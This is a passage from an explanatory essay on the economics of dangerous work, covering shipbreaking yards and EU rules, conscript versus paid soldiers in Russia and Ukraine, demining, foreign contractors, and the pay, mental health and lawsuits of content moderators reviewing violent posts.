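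The main legal dispute is whether beaching yards can meet the EU requirement to handle hazardous materials and waste on impermeable floors with drains. NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *European Commission Must Not Approve Beaching Yards on the Updated EU List* argues that none can, because oil and debris fall onto the tidal flat during the first cuts. Upgraded Indian yards have concrete floors for the later stage, when workers cut the large blocks into smaller pieces. The Commission evidently considered the yards' protections sufficient. The campaigners say those protections only partly contain the pollution, and point to a June 2026 spill at another Alang yard that left heavy fuel oil visible 10 kilometers away.

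They also doubt that local regulators will keep standards up between EU inspections. India's national auditor found in 2022 that the pollution board for Gujarat, the state that includes Alang, was short of staff and technical skill. In 2025 the board reclassified shipbreaking as less polluting and halved its inspections. The objection seems serious after what happened at Ferdous Steel, but it applies to nearly every yard in the region and doesn't show that these two are unsafe.

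The campaigners also cite the Basel Convention, a treaty that bars the export of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones. Shipowners reply that any yard that meets the EU's standards should qualify, wherever it is. *Shipping Groups Push EU to Approve Indian Ship Recycling Yards* (Schuler, 2026) reports their argument that rejecting compliant yards gives other yards less reason to invest. Both sides have money at stake, since shipowners get more per ton in India and the European recyclers who oppose the proposal would face new competitors.

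IndustriALL, a global federation of trade unions, sided with the yards. Its *Fair recognition for progress in Indian yards* (2026) credits talks between workers and employers for improvements at Alang. Its earlier *Solidarity visit to Alang shipbreaking yards* described low wages, long hours and insecure work, but also two yards where workers had protective equipment and could stop work they thought unsafe. The local union had more than 18,000 members in 2021, nearly all of them migrants, according to Brännmark (2021). The union knows the yards better than most outsiders, but its members' jobs depend on ships continuing to arrive.

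On November 25, 2026, the European Parliament voted to object to the two yards. The vote was not final, although The Maritime Executive's *EU Votes to Reject Indian Scrap Yards Despite Last-Minute Industry Push* (2026) makes it sound that way. Under EU procedure, the Commission adopts the list after a committee of member states gives its opinion. Parliament's objection obliges the Commission to review its proposal, not to withdraw it. In early December, the two yards were still off the list and the Commission had not announced a final decision.

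Listed yards are not always safe. In November 2025 falling scrap killed a worker at Temurtaşlar, an EU-approved yard in Turkey, according to an NGO statement that Sea and Job republished. And only ships that still fly an EU flag when they go for scrap have to use a listed yard. An owner who stands to gain $5 million by selling to South Asia can change the flag first for a tiny fraction of that sum.

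### What a worker's family can claim

A 2018 amendment to Bangladesh's labor law set compensation for a death at work at 200,000 taka, about $1,600. Nine such payments total less than $15,000, or about 0.1 percent of what a ship like the *Rasi* costs. Yards have sometimes paid several times the legal amount after publicized accidents. Under India's standard formula, the family of a 30-year-old who earned Rs 15,000 a month would receive about Rs 1.56 million, or roughly $18,000. At an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000, the Bangladeshi sum adds $1.60 a year to the expected cost of employing a worker, so it gives a yard almost no financial reason to prevent deaths.

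Families may do better by suing a company involved in selling the ship. In March 2018 Mohammed Khalil Mollah fell to his death while breaking up an oil tanker, formerly the *Maran Centaurus*, in Chattogram. His widow, Hamida Begum, sued Maran (UK) Ltd, a London company that she said had been responsible for the sale. A cash buyer had paid more than $16 million for the tanker. The sale contract called for the ship to go to a yard with good safety practices, but her lawyers argued that everyone involved knew the buyer would ignore this, because the price made sense only if the ship went to a South Asian beach.

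Maran asked the courts to dismiss *Begum v Maran* without a trial. English law does not usually hold one company responsible for harm caused by another, and the yard, not Maran, had put Mollah to work at a height without proper protection. An exception can apply when a company helped create the danger. In March 2021 the Court of Appeal refused to dismiss the claim because it was arguable that Maran had helped create the danger by sending the ship to a place where it knew workers would be at serious risk.

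The court did not decide whether Maran owed Mollah a duty of care, had been negligent, or had to pay his widow anything. It also left open whether she had sued too late. Bangladeshi law gave her one year, and the judges rejected her argument that the case concerned environmental damage and so fell under a longer English time limit. They ordered a separate hearing on whether the one-year limit would cause her undue hardship. The ruling is therefore more a warning to shipowners than a precedent that makes them liable.

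Even a clear precedent might not change where ships go. If a court awarded $500,000 for each death, and one worker died for every eight ships, the seller's expected cost would be about $63,000 a ship. An owner would still earn far more by selling to Bangladesh than to Turkey, but would have a reason to pay an inspector to stay at the yard and check that workers had harnesses and that someone had tested the tanks.

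## When do armies risk people instead of machines?

Unlike a shipbreaking yard, an army that drafts its soldiers doesn't have to offer a wage that somebody will accept. In the 1960s, several American economists argued that this made soldiers look cheaper than they were. Walter Oi, who had studied the draft for the Defense Department, defined its hidden cost as the gap between what a soldier earned and the least he would have accepted to join freely. He counted both draftees and men who volunteered only because they expected to be drafted. He estimated the cost at between $826 million and about $1.1 billion a year (Econlib, 2014).

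New soldiers in the mid-1960s earned about $45 a week, including food and housing, while most young men could make at least twice that in civilian jobs. In *Why Not a Volunteer Army?*, Milton Friedman described this gap as a tax that draftees paid in kind. He thought the low pay led the armed forces to waste people on tasks that machines could do.

Suppose ten soldiers unload supplies by hand, and a forklift and its driver could do the same work for $600 a week. Ten draftees cost the army $450 a week, so it uses them instead of the forklift. Ten volunteers at $90 each would cost $900, so the army would rent the forklift. Using draftees saves the army $150 a week, but the soldiers are paid $450 less than they would have demanded as volunteers, so the country as a whole is $300 worse off.

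The United States ended the draft in 1973. According to *Economics and the All-Volunteer Force* (Warner, Miller and Asch, 2007), the higher cost of junior soldiers then encouraged the armed forces to develop and adopt equipment that needs fewer operators. This took time because equipment already in service tends to need a fixed crew. *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties* (Horowitz, Simpson and Stam, 2011) compared losses in wars between states and found that volunteer armies suffered far fewer casualties than conscript ones. But countries often turn to a draft because they face a large war or a strong enemy, so the draft itself probably accounts for only part of the difference. Israel drafts most of its young people and still has one of the world's most heavily equipped armies.

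The main objection to a volunteer army is that a country may need more soldiers than it can afford to hire. To attract more volunteers, the army has to raise pay for everyone, including people who would have joined for less. Warner and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent more pay brings 12.5 percent more recruits. If that held at any scale, doubling recruitment would take about 74 percent more pay, and the wage bill would be about three and a half times as large. The taxes to cover it also discourage work and investment, causing a loss of perhaps 30 to 40 cents per dollar raised. Friedman accepted that in a major war a draft might do less harm than those taxes.

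Others defend the draft because it can spread the risk more equally, instead of leaving it to people who need the money. Whether it does depends on how the government picks draftees. Atkinson et al. found that under a selective draft, casualty rates in American counties varied with how the county voted, and that they became equal after the government switched to a lottery. Even a lottery puts the whole burden on the few people it picks, and none on families without children of draft age. Some supporters add that voters would be slower to back a war if everyone's children might have to fight. But most voters may be quicker to back one if only a small minority is drafted, and Warner and colleagues treat the question as open.

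### Russia's paid recruits

Russia now pays most of its new soldiers very well by local standards, but hundreds of thousands of its soldiers have still died. By November 6, 2026, journalists and volunteers had confirmed 286,000 Russian military deaths by name, according to Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026). Records that hackers took from Russia's statistics agency contain at least 490,000 registered military deaths through late September. Mediazona checked the leak against its own list, court rulings and other registries (*Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead*, 2026). Its estimate of the full toll, about 700,000, is less certain because it includes missing soldiers whose deaths officials may not register for a year or more.

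Some groups of Russian soldiers have faced more danger than others. In late 2022 the Wagner mercenary company formed recruited prisoners into assault groups near the city of Bakhmut, and by March 2023 prisoners were the largest category of the dead, according to Mediazona's *How many Russian soldiers died in the war with Ukraine* (2022, still updated). Volunteers have since overtaken them, making up more than 75,300 of the 206,202 dead whom journalists had named by spring 2026, compared with 23,100 prisoners and 18,200 mobilized men, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Over 206,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*. Officers made up to 10 percent of deaths early in the war and 2 to 3 percent by November 2024.

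Most of the Russian dead came from towns and villages with fewer than 100,000 people. Meduza's *Four years, 200,000 confirmed dead, yet major cities remain ‘largely untouched’* (2026) reports 476 confirmed deaths per 100,000 residents in Tyva, a poor region on the Mongolian border. BBC journalists found that losses rise with poverty. A demographer who reviewed the data thought poverty only partly explained the losses, because these regions also have low life expectancy and many men there may feel they have little to lose.

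Russia also recruits abroad. Meduza's *At least 11,000 foreign-born fighters have died fighting for Russia in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis of the leaked records, which found that 630 people born outside Russia died in 2022 and more than 5,500 in 2025. About half of the 11,335 foreign-born dead held Russian citizenship. Ukrainian officials say nearly 46,000 foreigners have signed contracts with the Russian army, according to Radio Svoboda's *Не подпишешь*, but no independent source has confirmed that number.

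Some of these men did not know what they were signing. Amnesty International's *Russia* (2026) concludes that recruiters often used deception and coercion. A Sri Lankan told Amnesty that a middleman had promised him work as a security guard. When he landed in Moscow, he had to sign papers in Russian, which he could not read, including an army contract. Two other Sri Lankans with similar stories said they were never paid. In Peru, middlemen have reportedly earned about $2,000 for each recruit, according to The Insider's *Russian recruiters lure foreigners with jobs in construction and IT* (2026). Recruits there also signed powers of attorney that could give others access to their money.

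The average bonus for Russians who signed up to fight was about 2.1 million rubles ($25,000) in late 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia’s regions keep raising and slashing bonuses for signing up to fight* (2026). Average pay in Russia is roughly 100,000 rubles a month, so the bonus equals about 21 months' earnings. A man who makes 50,000 rubles a month in a poor region would need three and a half years to earn as much. If he enlists and dies in the war, the federal government owes his family more than 10 million rubles.

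These sums are large, but they may cover only a small part of the risk recruits take. Recruits' chance of dying is unknown. If one in four dies within a year, the expected death payment is 2.5 million rubles, and frontline pay of about 210,000 a month adds perhaps 1.3 million to what a recruit would have earned at home. With the bonus, the total is 5.9 million rubles per recruit. Dividing by the one-in-four risk gives about $280,000 per expected death. Scaling the American value of a statistical life by income gives about $2 million for Russia, so on these assumptions the payments cover about a seventh of the harm. The true gap may be wider, because people usually want much more for each added percentage point of risk when the risk is already this high.

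The bonus also gives commanders little reason to be careful, because the state has already paid it. A shipbreaker can leave a job he thinks has become too dangerous, but a Russian soldier's contract runs until the government lifts its mobilization decree. Sending him on a mission that adds a 10 percent chance of death costs the state about 1 million rubles in expected benefits, and the expected cost of replacing him adds little. In *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high*, Kluge (2026) estimates that Russia signed 327,000 contracts from January to November and will spend more than 1 trillion rubles on recruitment this year, which works out to about 2.8 million per recruit.

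Russia can draft people for almost nothing instead of paying volunteers, but the deaths of conscripts and reservists are more politically damaging than those of volunteers. It drafts young men every year, and Vladimir Putin promised in March 2022 to keep them out of combat. The state has broken that promise many times, and Mediazona has confirmed the deaths of at least 350 conscripts, though they are a tiny share of all Russian military deaths. When Putin mobilized reservists that September, hundreds of thousands of men left the country.

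Volunteers come mostly from places with little influence, and the public can tell itself that they chose to go. Janis Kluge, a German economist who tracks Russian budgets, argues in *Russian recruitment roundup, September 2026* (Kluge, 2026) that death payments also quiet the families and make their neighbors jealous, which weakens sympathy for them. Regional governments gain little from this, since Moscow judges them on how many recruits they find, and several have cut their own death payments. Bashkortostan's fell from 2 million rubles to 100,000 in about a year. Kluge's explanation fits these cuts, but Russia also jails people who protest against the war, so it is hard to know how much of the quiet is due to the payments.

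### Ukraine's robots

Ukraine has rapidly expanded its use of ground robots, even though it drafts most of its soldiers and, by the economists' argument, should be slow to replace them with machines. The robots completed 31,769 missions in November 2026, up from 7,511 in January, for a total of 203,019 over the eleven months, according to UNN's *Понад 200 тисяч місій за 11 місяців* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* notes that the missions in the defense ministry's total brought supplies to the front or carried wounded soldiers back. People operate most of these robots remotely.

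A shortage of soldiers is probably a large part of the reason Ukraine uses machines in place of people. Its population is much smaller than Russia's, and in January 2026 its defense minister said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. A draft keeps soldiers cheap only while the government can find more people to draft. Drones have also made the roads near the front so deadly that a supply run may be as dangerous as fighting.

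Common supply robots cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000, far less than Ukraine or Russia pays in compensation for a soldier's death. Ukraine publishes no overall failure rate, but crews lose many robots to drones, mines, mud and broken radio links. In late 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion reported needing seven attempts to evacuate one wounded soldier by robot. If a robot costs $15,000 and lasts five trips, each trip costs $3,000, not counting operators and repairs. Ukraine owes a dead soldier's family 15 million hryvnias, about $333,000, so the trip pays for itself if it lowers one soldier's chance of dying by 0.9 percentage points. A robot that lasts only one trip would have to lower it by 4.5 points. Russia's death payment is smaller, so the same robots would have to lower the risk by almost three times as much.

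The mission count doesn't show how many lives the robots saved, because some trips replaced a truck or a soldier carrying a backpack, while others may have been too dangerous for anyone to risk on foot. Robots have done less well in combat. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the attack, though he expects Ukraine to build enough robots for later attacks to succeed.

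Russia also buys ground robots, even though its recruits are cheap. Ukrainian officials say they hit more than 4,000 of these robots in 2026 and that the losses forced Russia to send troops and armor on supply runs. But Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. The numbers are therefore doubtful, but the account is plausible, because an army that signs about 1,000 recruits a day can fall back on people when its robots run out.

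### The workers on American bases

The United States had no draft when it invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, and it hired contractors for much of the work that soldiers once did. In March 2011 about 60,000 of its roughly 155,000 contract workers in the two countries were neither American nor local. Many were Nepalis, Indians, Filipinos and Ugandans who cooked, cleaned, drove trucks and guarded gates, often for a few hundred dollars a month.

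The Defense Base Act, an American law, requires contractors to insure these workers whatever their nationality. A widow without children gets half of her husband's pay for life. If he earned $500 a month, she gets $3,000 a year. Forty years of those payments are worth about $60,000 today at a 4 percent discount rate. But the law lets an insurer settle with a foreigner living abroad for half the value of the future payments, so she might get only $30,000. When an enemy attack causes the death, the US government reimburses the insurer. The contractor therefore has almost no financial reason to prevent such deaths, even if everyone follows the law.

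The journalist T. Christian Miller reported for ProPublica in 2009 that many injured foreign workers and bereaved families got nothing, often because nobody had told them about the workers' insurance. In August 2004, militants in Iraq kidnapped and murdered 12 Nepalis on their way to an American base. Some of the Nepalis had thought they were going to work in a hotel in Jordan. Almost four years later, a US Labor Department judge ordered the subcontractor to compensate the families.

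Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that about 8,000 contractors died in America's wars after 2001, compared with about 7,000 service members. The contractor figure includes an allowance for foreign deaths that companies never reported. The Pentagon announces soldiers' deaths by name but not contractors', so contractors' deaths also did little political damage.

### Clearing mines by hand

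Deminers often work by hand beside machines that could cover the same ground far faster. A deminer with a metal detector clears roughly 10 to 50 square meters a day, while a flail, which beats the soil with spinning chains, can cover several thousand. The illustrative costs below assume that each deminer costs $10,000 a year, including equipment and support staff, and that a $500,000 flail costs $225,000 a year to own and run.

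| | Deminers alone | Flail, then deminers to check |
|---|---|---|
| Area per year | 6,600 square meters per deminer | 450,000 square meters if the flail works 150 days |
| Cost per square meter | About $1.50 | About $1, or $2 if the flail works only 50 days |
| Thoroughness | High, if the team follows procedure | High after the check, but a flail alone can miss or break up mines |
| Main danger | Setting off a mine while digging it up | Mines that the flail damaged and left behind |

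A farmer needs to know that the field has no mines left, so clearing 95 percent of them is not enough. Flails also work badly on steep, wooded or waterlogged land, and a machine that has to travel between small sites spends much of the year idle. So in many minefields, people do the work because no machine can finish it. Where the land is flat and open, an organization that can't raise $500,000 for a flail may have to use people, even though the flail would do the job more cheaply.

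Few organizations publish how many hours their deminers work, so reliable accident rates are hard to find. Machine operators are almost certainly safer, because they sit behind armor or steer from a distance. But deminers usually have protective gear, training, insurance and a medic on site, and they make up only a percent or two of recorded mine casualties worldwide. Most victims are civilians, so delaying clearance until a better machine arrives could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

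### Moving the danger to civilians

Machines can also protect soldiers by putting other people in more danger. Martin Shaw, a British sociologist, calls this "risk-transfer war" in *The New Western Way of War* (2005). He argues that since Vietnam, Western governments have avoided losing soldiers because those deaths reduce their support at home, and have accepted that more civilians and local allies will die as a result.

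NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo is one of his main examples. The alliance lost nobody in combat in 78 days, while Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from NATO bombs. For much of the campaign, pilots stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defenses, and in April they hit a refugee convoy they had mistaken for a military column. Flying lower might have prevented that mistake. But a ground invasion would not necessarily have killed fewer civilians, since battles for towns often kill thousands.

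Defenders of remote weapons reply that an operator who is in no danger can watch for longer and has no need to shoot first. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that armies have a duty to use drones where they work as well as crewed aircraft, because they spare soldiers needless risk. But Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes from crewed aircraft. He and his co-author, Sarah Holewinski, recommended better training, which suggests that training was part of the problem.

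Operators who have time to watch a target can still misjudge it. In August 2021 American operators followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, decided that it carried a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an American aid group. Other operators may see that people are civilians and not care. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, although the drones' cameras should help operators tell civilians from soldiers.

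An army that gave civilian deaths their full weight would sometimes put its own soldiers at more risk, or not strike at all. In Afghanistan, American forces usually paid a few thousand dollars to the family of a civilian they had killed, and many families got nothing. The family of an American soldier killed in the war received $100,000 from the government and, in most cases, another $400,000 in life insurance.

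## Why do people still review violent and abusive content?

Phones and drones film much of modern war, and many of the videos end up on social media, where platforms have to decide whether they break the rules and should be removed. This kind of work is called content moderation. Software makes most of the decisions, but some people still watch killings, rapes and child abuse for a living. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes the typical outsourced moderator as reviewing hundreds of posts a day for low pay, with a few seconds for each. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports that 40,000 people work on safety and security, though only some of them review posts.

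### How a post reaches a person

When someone uploads a picture or video, the platform first checks whether it is a copy of something already banned. Software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the image. If the hash matches one on a list of known child abuse or terrorist material, the platform can block the upload without anyone looking at it again.

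Platforms run new posts through a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. A platform might remove everything that scores above 95 percent, leave up everything below 50 percent and put the rest in a queue for human moderators. Posts that users report can also join the queue, which platforms often sort by potential harm and how fast a post is spreading. A moderator decides whether to remove the post and under which rule, and an auditor rechecks a sample of those decisions. Contractors usually set targets for speed and accuracy. Users can appeal, and EU law bars all but the smallest platforms from deciding appeals by software alone.

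Even a good classifier raises many false alarms, because harmful posts are rare. Suppose 1 post in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of a million posts, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so removing every flagged post would mean about 11 mistakes for each correct removal. A stricter threshold would cut false alarms but miss more harmful posts. YouTube relied more on software in 2020, when the pandemic sent many reviewers home. It removed about twice as many videos as before, restored about four times as many on appeal, and brought back more human review that autumn.

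Models make many of their mistakes by misjudging context. The same video of a killing may be propaganda when a militia posts it and evidence when a human rights group does. Models handle context much better than they did in 2020, but they generally have less training data in languages such as Amharic or Oromo than in English, and slang changes quickly.

Footage of new events is also hard for software to detect. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Facebook's software did not flag the video. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and removed another 300,000 that had got through. Many users had cropped or re-filmed the video, which changed its hash.

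### What people and models cost

Moderators in Kenya who reviewed Facebook posts say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while those in other countries earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). If a moderator reviews 400 posts in eight hours, the labor costs about 4 cents a post in Kenya and 38 cents at the higher wage. A small language model can read a short post and the relevant rules for a few hundredths of a cent. Video costs more to review, but models are usually still cheaper than people. Low wages therefore cannot fully explain why platforms use people for this work, although they can explain it for shipbreaking on Bangladesh's beaches. A platform that pays people to review content must expect them to make fewer or less costly mistakes than a model would.

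In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and several models found material advertisers would want to avoid in about 1,500 videos. On a score that counts both missed violations and false alarms, where 1 means neither occurred, people scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91. The people cost $974, and the best models less than $60. The researchers worked for Zefr, a company that sells this kind of screening. They judged accuracy against labels made by people, which probably favors people.

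Academic researchers with no product to sell have found larger gaps, but they tested older models. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the rules of 95 Reddit communities and found a median accuracy of 64 percent. Current models are far better, so neither study gives a reliable error rate for late 2026.

Low wages make it worthwhile for platforms to have people check more posts, including violent and abusive ones. If a person is right 5 percentage points more often than a model, paying the extra 4 cents for a Kenyan moderator is worthwhile when an average mistake costs the platform more than about 90 cents. At the higher wage, the mistake would have to cost more than $7.

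Platforms and their contractors cut many moderation jobs in 2025, but software did not take over all of the work. Telus, a contractor, laid off about 2,000 people in Barcelona after Meta ended a contract there, and Meta said it was moving the work to other sites. TikTok planned to replace about 150 jobs in Berlin and more than 400 in London with a mix of AI and outside contractors. The company said software already made more than 85 percent of its removals.

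In April 2026 the outsourcing company Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama had closed its moderation center there three years earlier, so the layoffs are poor evidence that software is replacing moderators.

A platform can also need fewer moderators because it enforces fewer rules. In January 2025 Meta greatly reduced its automated detection, as Blackwell notes, and began to rely more on user reports for less serious violations. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals had been mistakes.

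### Does automation leave people with worse material?

Moderators and researchers often say that automation leaves people fewer but worse posts to review. This could easily happen. For example, ten moderators might review 1,000 posts a day, of which 700 are spam or mild insults and 300 are graphic. If software then handles 90 percent of the mild posts and half of the graphic ones, 70 mild and 150 graphic posts remain. Moderators as a group see half as much graphic material, but if the company cuts its staff in proportion to the remaining posts, each moderator still reviews 100 posts a day, and 68 of them are graphic instead of 30. Similarly, machines reduced deaths in American coal mines after 1950 mainly by reducing the number of miners.

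Automation could also make the material that people review less graphic. Hash matching removes many copies of the worst material, and the posts that confuse a classifier are often fairly mild, such as borderline nudity or satire. Platforms do not publish how graphic their human review queues are or how that has changed, so either effect is plausible but untested.

### What the work does to moderators

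The best recent evidence on moderators' health comes from *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also studied 45 workers in the Seattle area, including 19 moderators and 26 data labelers and technical support staff with similar pay, age and education. On questionnaires, about 26 percent of the moderators in both samples had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5 percent of the contractors' moderators and 42 percent of those in Seattle had probable depression. These rates are several times those in the general population.

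Trained interviewers also assessed the Seattle workers, with less alarming results for PTSD:

| | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, by interview | 5% (one person) | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% | 0% |
| Major depression at some point in life, by interview | 58% | 27% |
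| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

Five moderators crossed the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but only one met the criteria in an interview. If the questionnaire overstated PTSD by the same ratio among the contractors' moderators, their true rate would be about 5 percent, but this estimate is very uncertain because the ratio comes from so few people.

Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's, a very large gap. But the moderators averaged only 5.6 on a scale that runs to 80. Interviewers also scored symptoms only in people whose experiences counted as trauma, which was true of only one of the 26 people in the comparison group. The other 25 seem to have been averaged in as zeros, so the scoring method may explain part of the gap.

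A bigger problem is that the researchers did not assess anyone before the job began, so they cannot tell whether moderation caused the illness. Some of the 11 moderators who had ever had major depression may have had it before they started, and people with such a history may be more likely to end up in this work. The study could also understate the harm, because moderators who became ill may have quit before the researchers reached them. A study that assessed new moderators before their first shift, and kept following those who left, could separate these explanations.

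In both samples, moderators were more depressed if they thought their employer cared little about wellness or if they coped by avoidance, such as drinking or giving up on the problem. Habitual negative thoughts, such as "I am a failure", were the strongest predictor of both depression and PTSD, but they are also a symptom of depression, so their link to depression is partly circular. Depressed people may also view their workplace more negatively. Still, avoidant coping at the start of the study predicted worse symptoms three months later in Seattle, which makes it less likely that the symptoms simply came first.

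In the contractor sample, moderators who had told more people about their work had milder symptoms. If talking helps, the secrecy agreements that many contractors impose could harm them.

Ruth Spence, a British psychologist, and her colleagues had earlier surveyed 167 moderators and found clinical levels of distress in 53 percent. A second survey of 160 moderators, recruited through a technology company, gave similar results. Both surveys used short screening questions for general distress, which cannot identify PTSD or any other particular illness. Moderators who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with hours of exposure, but most of their moderators spent only two to four hours a day on such material, so the study could easily have missed the effect of an eight-hour day.

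### Facebook's moderators in Nairobi

Moderators in Nairobi say they spent eight hours a day or more on disturbing posts. Sama, a San Francisco company, opened a moderation center there for Facebook in 2019. It did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Knowing a region's languages and politics made moderators valuable, but it could also make the work more harmful to them. One moderator told a court that he had reviewed videos of the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. On his first day, he said, he watched a video of Boko Haram militants in Nigeria forcing five men to dig their own graves and then killing them.

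Workers there told the Associated Press they earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, had defended local pay levels by arguing that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". But Daniel Motaung, whom Sama recruited from South Africa in 2019, alleges that its advertisements described jobs such as "call centre agents" and did not mention disturbing content. If so, the wage could not have included extra pay for the risk of viewing it.

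Doctors later diagnosed Motaung with PTSD and severe depression. He tried to organize a union, and Sama fired him. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging forced labor, human trafficking, poor mental health support and union busting, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Sama denied the allegations and said it had fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta argued that it had never employed him and was not registered in Kenya. His lawyers replied that Sama was Meta's agent, because the moderators worked in Facebook's systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time.

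In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and announced that it was leaving content moderation. About 185 people joined a second lawsuit. They allege that the dismissals were retaliation and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. All three companies deny the claims and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health at work.

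More than 140 of these moderators have diagnoses of severe PTSD or other disorders, according to Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused ‘severe PTSD’*. That is about three in four, compared with one PTSD diagnosis among the 19 moderators interviewed in Seattle. Ian Kanyanya, the psychiatrist who examined the Kenyan group, said many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. He examined them for a lawsuit, without a comparison group, and losing their jobs may have worsened their condition. But they were exposed for longer and paid much less than the Seattle moderators, so a real difference in harm would not be surprising.

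Court papers put the moderators' medical insurance coverage at around 50,000 shillings each, less than a month's pay. The moderators, their families or public hospitals would have to pay for any care beyond that. As long as Meta is not legally responsible for the moderators, *L* in Meta's cost formula is zero.

For years the courts dealt mainly with whether the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. The labor court ruled in February and April 2023 that they could. In June it called Meta their "principal" employer in an interim ruling, according to DW's *Kenya*. Settlement talks collapsed that October.

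In September 2024 the Court of Appeal agreed that Kenyan courts could hear both cases. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reports that it also lifted orders that had kept the moderators employed, and criticized the lower court for ordering psychiatric care before hearing the companies' side. Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports that Meta then tried to take the question to the Supreme Court, but a labor court judge refused to pause the case in the meantime.

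The labor court was due to rule in both cases on February 12, 2026, but postponed its decisions, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it ruled in favor of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The ruling may have been another procedural victory rather than a finding that the companies had broken the law. In August another 30 former Sama workers sued, partly over labeling video from Meta's smart glasses to train AI.

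Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation, which suggests the moderators had not yet received any.

Some of the work has moved to Ghana. In 2025 the Guardian reported that a contractor in Accra was moderating Meta's content, with base pay for moderators starting at about £64 a month.

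### The American settlement

American moderators got money much sooner. Selena Scola, who had reviewed Facebook posts for a contractor in California, sued Facebook in September 2018. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. The deal covered more than 10,000 people who had worked for Facebook's contractors in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida since 2015. Each was to get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000.

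Like the Kenyans, these moderators worked for contractors. That may have helped them sue Facebook, because workers' compensation generally prevents American employees from suing their own employer but not another company. Facebook settled, so no court decided whether it owed the moderators a duty of care.

The average is about $4,600 a person before lawyers' fees. Facebook's revenue in 2020 was about $86 billion, so the whole sum equaled a little over five hours of revenue. The Kenyan moderators are each asking for 50 million shillings, or nearly $390,000, for mental distress alone. Even if they win, the court could award much less.

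### Which protections work?

Under the settlement, Facebook also agreed to give moderators tools that mute videos and show them in black and white, and to require contractors to offer regular sessions with licensed counselors. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019), two Google researchers, tested grayscale and blurring with people doing real review work. Grayscale significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with.

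In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease let online workers uncover parts of a blurred image as needed. This reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. Both experiments measured feelings over a short period, so they cannot show whether the tools prevent PTSD or depression. Speed targets may also discourage moderators from using any tool that takes an extra click.

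The evidence for counseling is weaker still. Gauthier and colleagues recommend brief training in challenging negative thoughts, which reduces depression in other groups, but they did not test it on moderators. They also suggest stress-reduction exercises and supportive teams. Moderators may not speak freely to a counselor paid by their employer, particularly if they fear losing their job.

Limiting the hours moderators spend on disturbing material probably helps, since Spence's surveys link exposure to distress, but a trial would have to confirm it. Such a limit would not cost much. If a platform paid Kenyan moderators for eight hours but showed them posts for only four, each review would cost about 9 cents, less than a quarter of the cost at the higher wage.

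## Who does the harmful work of training and testing AI models?

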